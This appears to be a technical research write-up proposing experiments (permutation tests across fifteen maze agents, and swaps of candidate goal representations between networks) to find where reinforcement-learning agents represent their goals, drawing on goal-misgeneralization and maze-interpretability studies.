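*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent heading for one of the possible goal squares or by it following some arbitrary policy. In a small grid, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. The test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

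### An experiment with fifteen agents

One experiment could settle most of these questions. It would use random mazes that each contain a cheese, a gem and a ring in independently chosen places. Each of three rewards would give 1 for reaching a different object and a small penalty for touching either of the others. Every agent would then have a reason to encode all three positions, and no corner or wall would mark where the target is, the way one did in CoinRun.

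Train five agents from different seeds on each reward. The 15 agents form 15 × 14/2 = 105 pairs. Each reward has 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs of its own, so 30 pairs share a reward and 75 don't. The analysis has four steps:

1. Present the same states to all 15 agents, drawn equally from the states each agent visits.
2. Measure how different each pair's representations are, at layers chosen in advance.
3. Calculate T, the average difference over the 75 pairs with different rewards minus the average over the 30 pairs with the same reward.
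4. Shuffle the reward labels among the 15 agents, recalculate T, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of all the labellings, including the true one, that give a T at least as large as the true one.

The experimenter has to shuffle agents rather than pairs, because each agent appears in 14 of the 105 pairs and the pairs therefore aren't independent. An agent that failed to learn would affect 4 of the 30 same-reward pairs and 10 of the 75 others. That is 13.3% of each set, so it would make T noisier without pushing it in either direction. There are 126,126 ways to divide 15 agents into three groups of five, so a real effect could be clearly distinguished from chance.

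Five seeds may still be too few to measure the size of an effect. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that different seeds can produce completely different learning curves, and uses 30 seeds for each combination of method and environment. Thirty seeds per reward would mean 90 agents and 4,005 pairs. Five is a reasonable start if training takes a lot of compute, but a null result with five seeds would be weak evidence that the reward makes no difference.

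As in null calibration, each shuffle must repeat any search for the best layer. Reporting every layer separately also helps, because *From Plato to Aristotle* found that calibrating the best score over all pairs of layers can hide a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85.

A large T shows that the reward affects the representations, but the effect could come from values, policies or visitation rather than goals. Repeating the experiment with all 15 agents trained on the same recorded data would test whether visitation explains it.

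The experimenter should also repeat the whole design with several learning algorithms, since DQN and PPO agents represented the same maze differently. Using DQN, PPO and Deep SARSA makes 45 agents. The experimenter should shuffle labels only among agents trained with the same algorithm, and should save each agent at several points in training, because Halvagal and colleagues found that each algorithm's characteristic grouping of states appeared before performance peaked.

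### What averaging cancels

One might hope to avoid many of these controls by comparing agent A with agents trained on many other rewards and averaging the differences. Anything peculiar to one of the other agents should then cancel out. Suppose the agents' activations are already aligned, and write agent A's activations in some state as s + a + e. Here s is what all the agents share, a is everything that reward A consistently causes, and e is the effect of A's seed. The other agents have activations s + bᵢ + eᵢ. The average difference is

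a + e − average of (bᵢ + eᵢ).

Averaging reduces noise. If all the bᵢ and eᵢ are independent, have mean zero and have size 1, the last term shrinks to √2/√100 ≈ 0.14 after 100 comparisons. Averaging five agents trained on reward A also reduces e to 0.45 of its size.

Averaging the differences can't separate the parts of a, which include agent A's goal, its values, its policy and the effects of the states to which reward A leads it, because all of these recur with every seed. Averaging also can't recover anything in s, which all the agents share. If every agent pursues keys or runs to the end of the level, that goal contributes zero to every difference and so to the average. If the other agents share a feature that A lacks, the bᵢ don't average to zero, and the result attributes that feature to A with the opposite sign.

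### Exchanging the candidate

A structure that passes all these controls is still only a candidate. To test it, the experimenter replaces that structure in one agent with the corresponding structure from an agent with a different reward. In the maze with three objects, the experimenter should accept the candidate as a goal representation if:

- the receiving agent now goes to the donor's object, in mazes that played no part in finding the candidate,
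- it gets there about as reliably and directly as the donor does, without touching the other objects,
- an exchange between two agents with the same reward changes little, and
- an exchange of a random structure of the same size doesn't redirect the agent.

If the candidate goal representation is in the activations, the experimenter needs an alignment map to translate it between the networks. As with stitching layers, the map must be fit to activations, not to reward. If the candidate is a set of readout weights, the experimenter can swap the weights directly, which is easiest between an agent and its retrained copy.

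The exchange should also expose most of the false candidates:

| What the experimenter actually exchanged | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A goal representation | The agent goes to the donor's object, competently |
| A value feature in the critic | No change in the agent's choices |
| A plan for one particular maze | The agent follows the donor's route and runs into walls in other mazes |
| State detail, such as the position of a wall | The agent pursues its old object, less competently |
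| A seed-specific feature | Little change, or general damage |

In *ManipScope*, a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a robot policy's internal representations with those from a run with a different instruction. The predicted actions changed, but the results didn't establish that the policy had adopted the other run's goal. The experimenter therefore needs to measure movement towards the other run's target object, not just any change in actions.

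The benchmark's behavioural test can be adapted for this purpose. It starts the robot from the same state under several instructions, each naming a different target, and counts the states in which the robot follows every instruction. A robot that always prefers the same target scores zero. Ten robot policies together succeeded in 3.9% of 1,000 states, below the 16% expected from choosing without regard to the instruction. An agent based on GPT-6 reached 88%, so the tasks were possible. For the maze agents, the experimenter could start from the same state each time and insert the structure from a donor trained on each reward in turn. An agent that ignored the inserted structure and chose objects at random would match all three donors 3.7% of the time (1/27).

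The maze study by Mini and colleagues shows how far a real network can meet these standards. They found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced those channels' activations with activations from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the point where it had to choose. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

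They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but this didn't work for every location. They scored how likely the agent was to take the direct path to each target, using the geometric mean of its action probabilities along the path. In 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

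This is good evidence that the agent uses these channels to steer, and the redirected agent keeps much of its skill. But the edits change where the agent represents the cheese as being, not whether it seeks cheese. An agent that sought a gem might use cheese-tracking channels to avoid the cheese. Testing this would require a donor agent trained on a different reward, which this study didn't have.

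The same redundancy makes a failed exchange hard to interpret, because replacing one of several copies of a goal may do almost nothing. An experimenter can test for this by first exchanging all the candidates together and then leaving them out one at a time. If exchanging the full set doesn't redirect the agent, the goal may be somewhere the comparison didn't cover, such as in the structure both agents share. Exchanging the coin and gem detectors of the two CoinRun agents would fail this way, because both agents would still run to the right.
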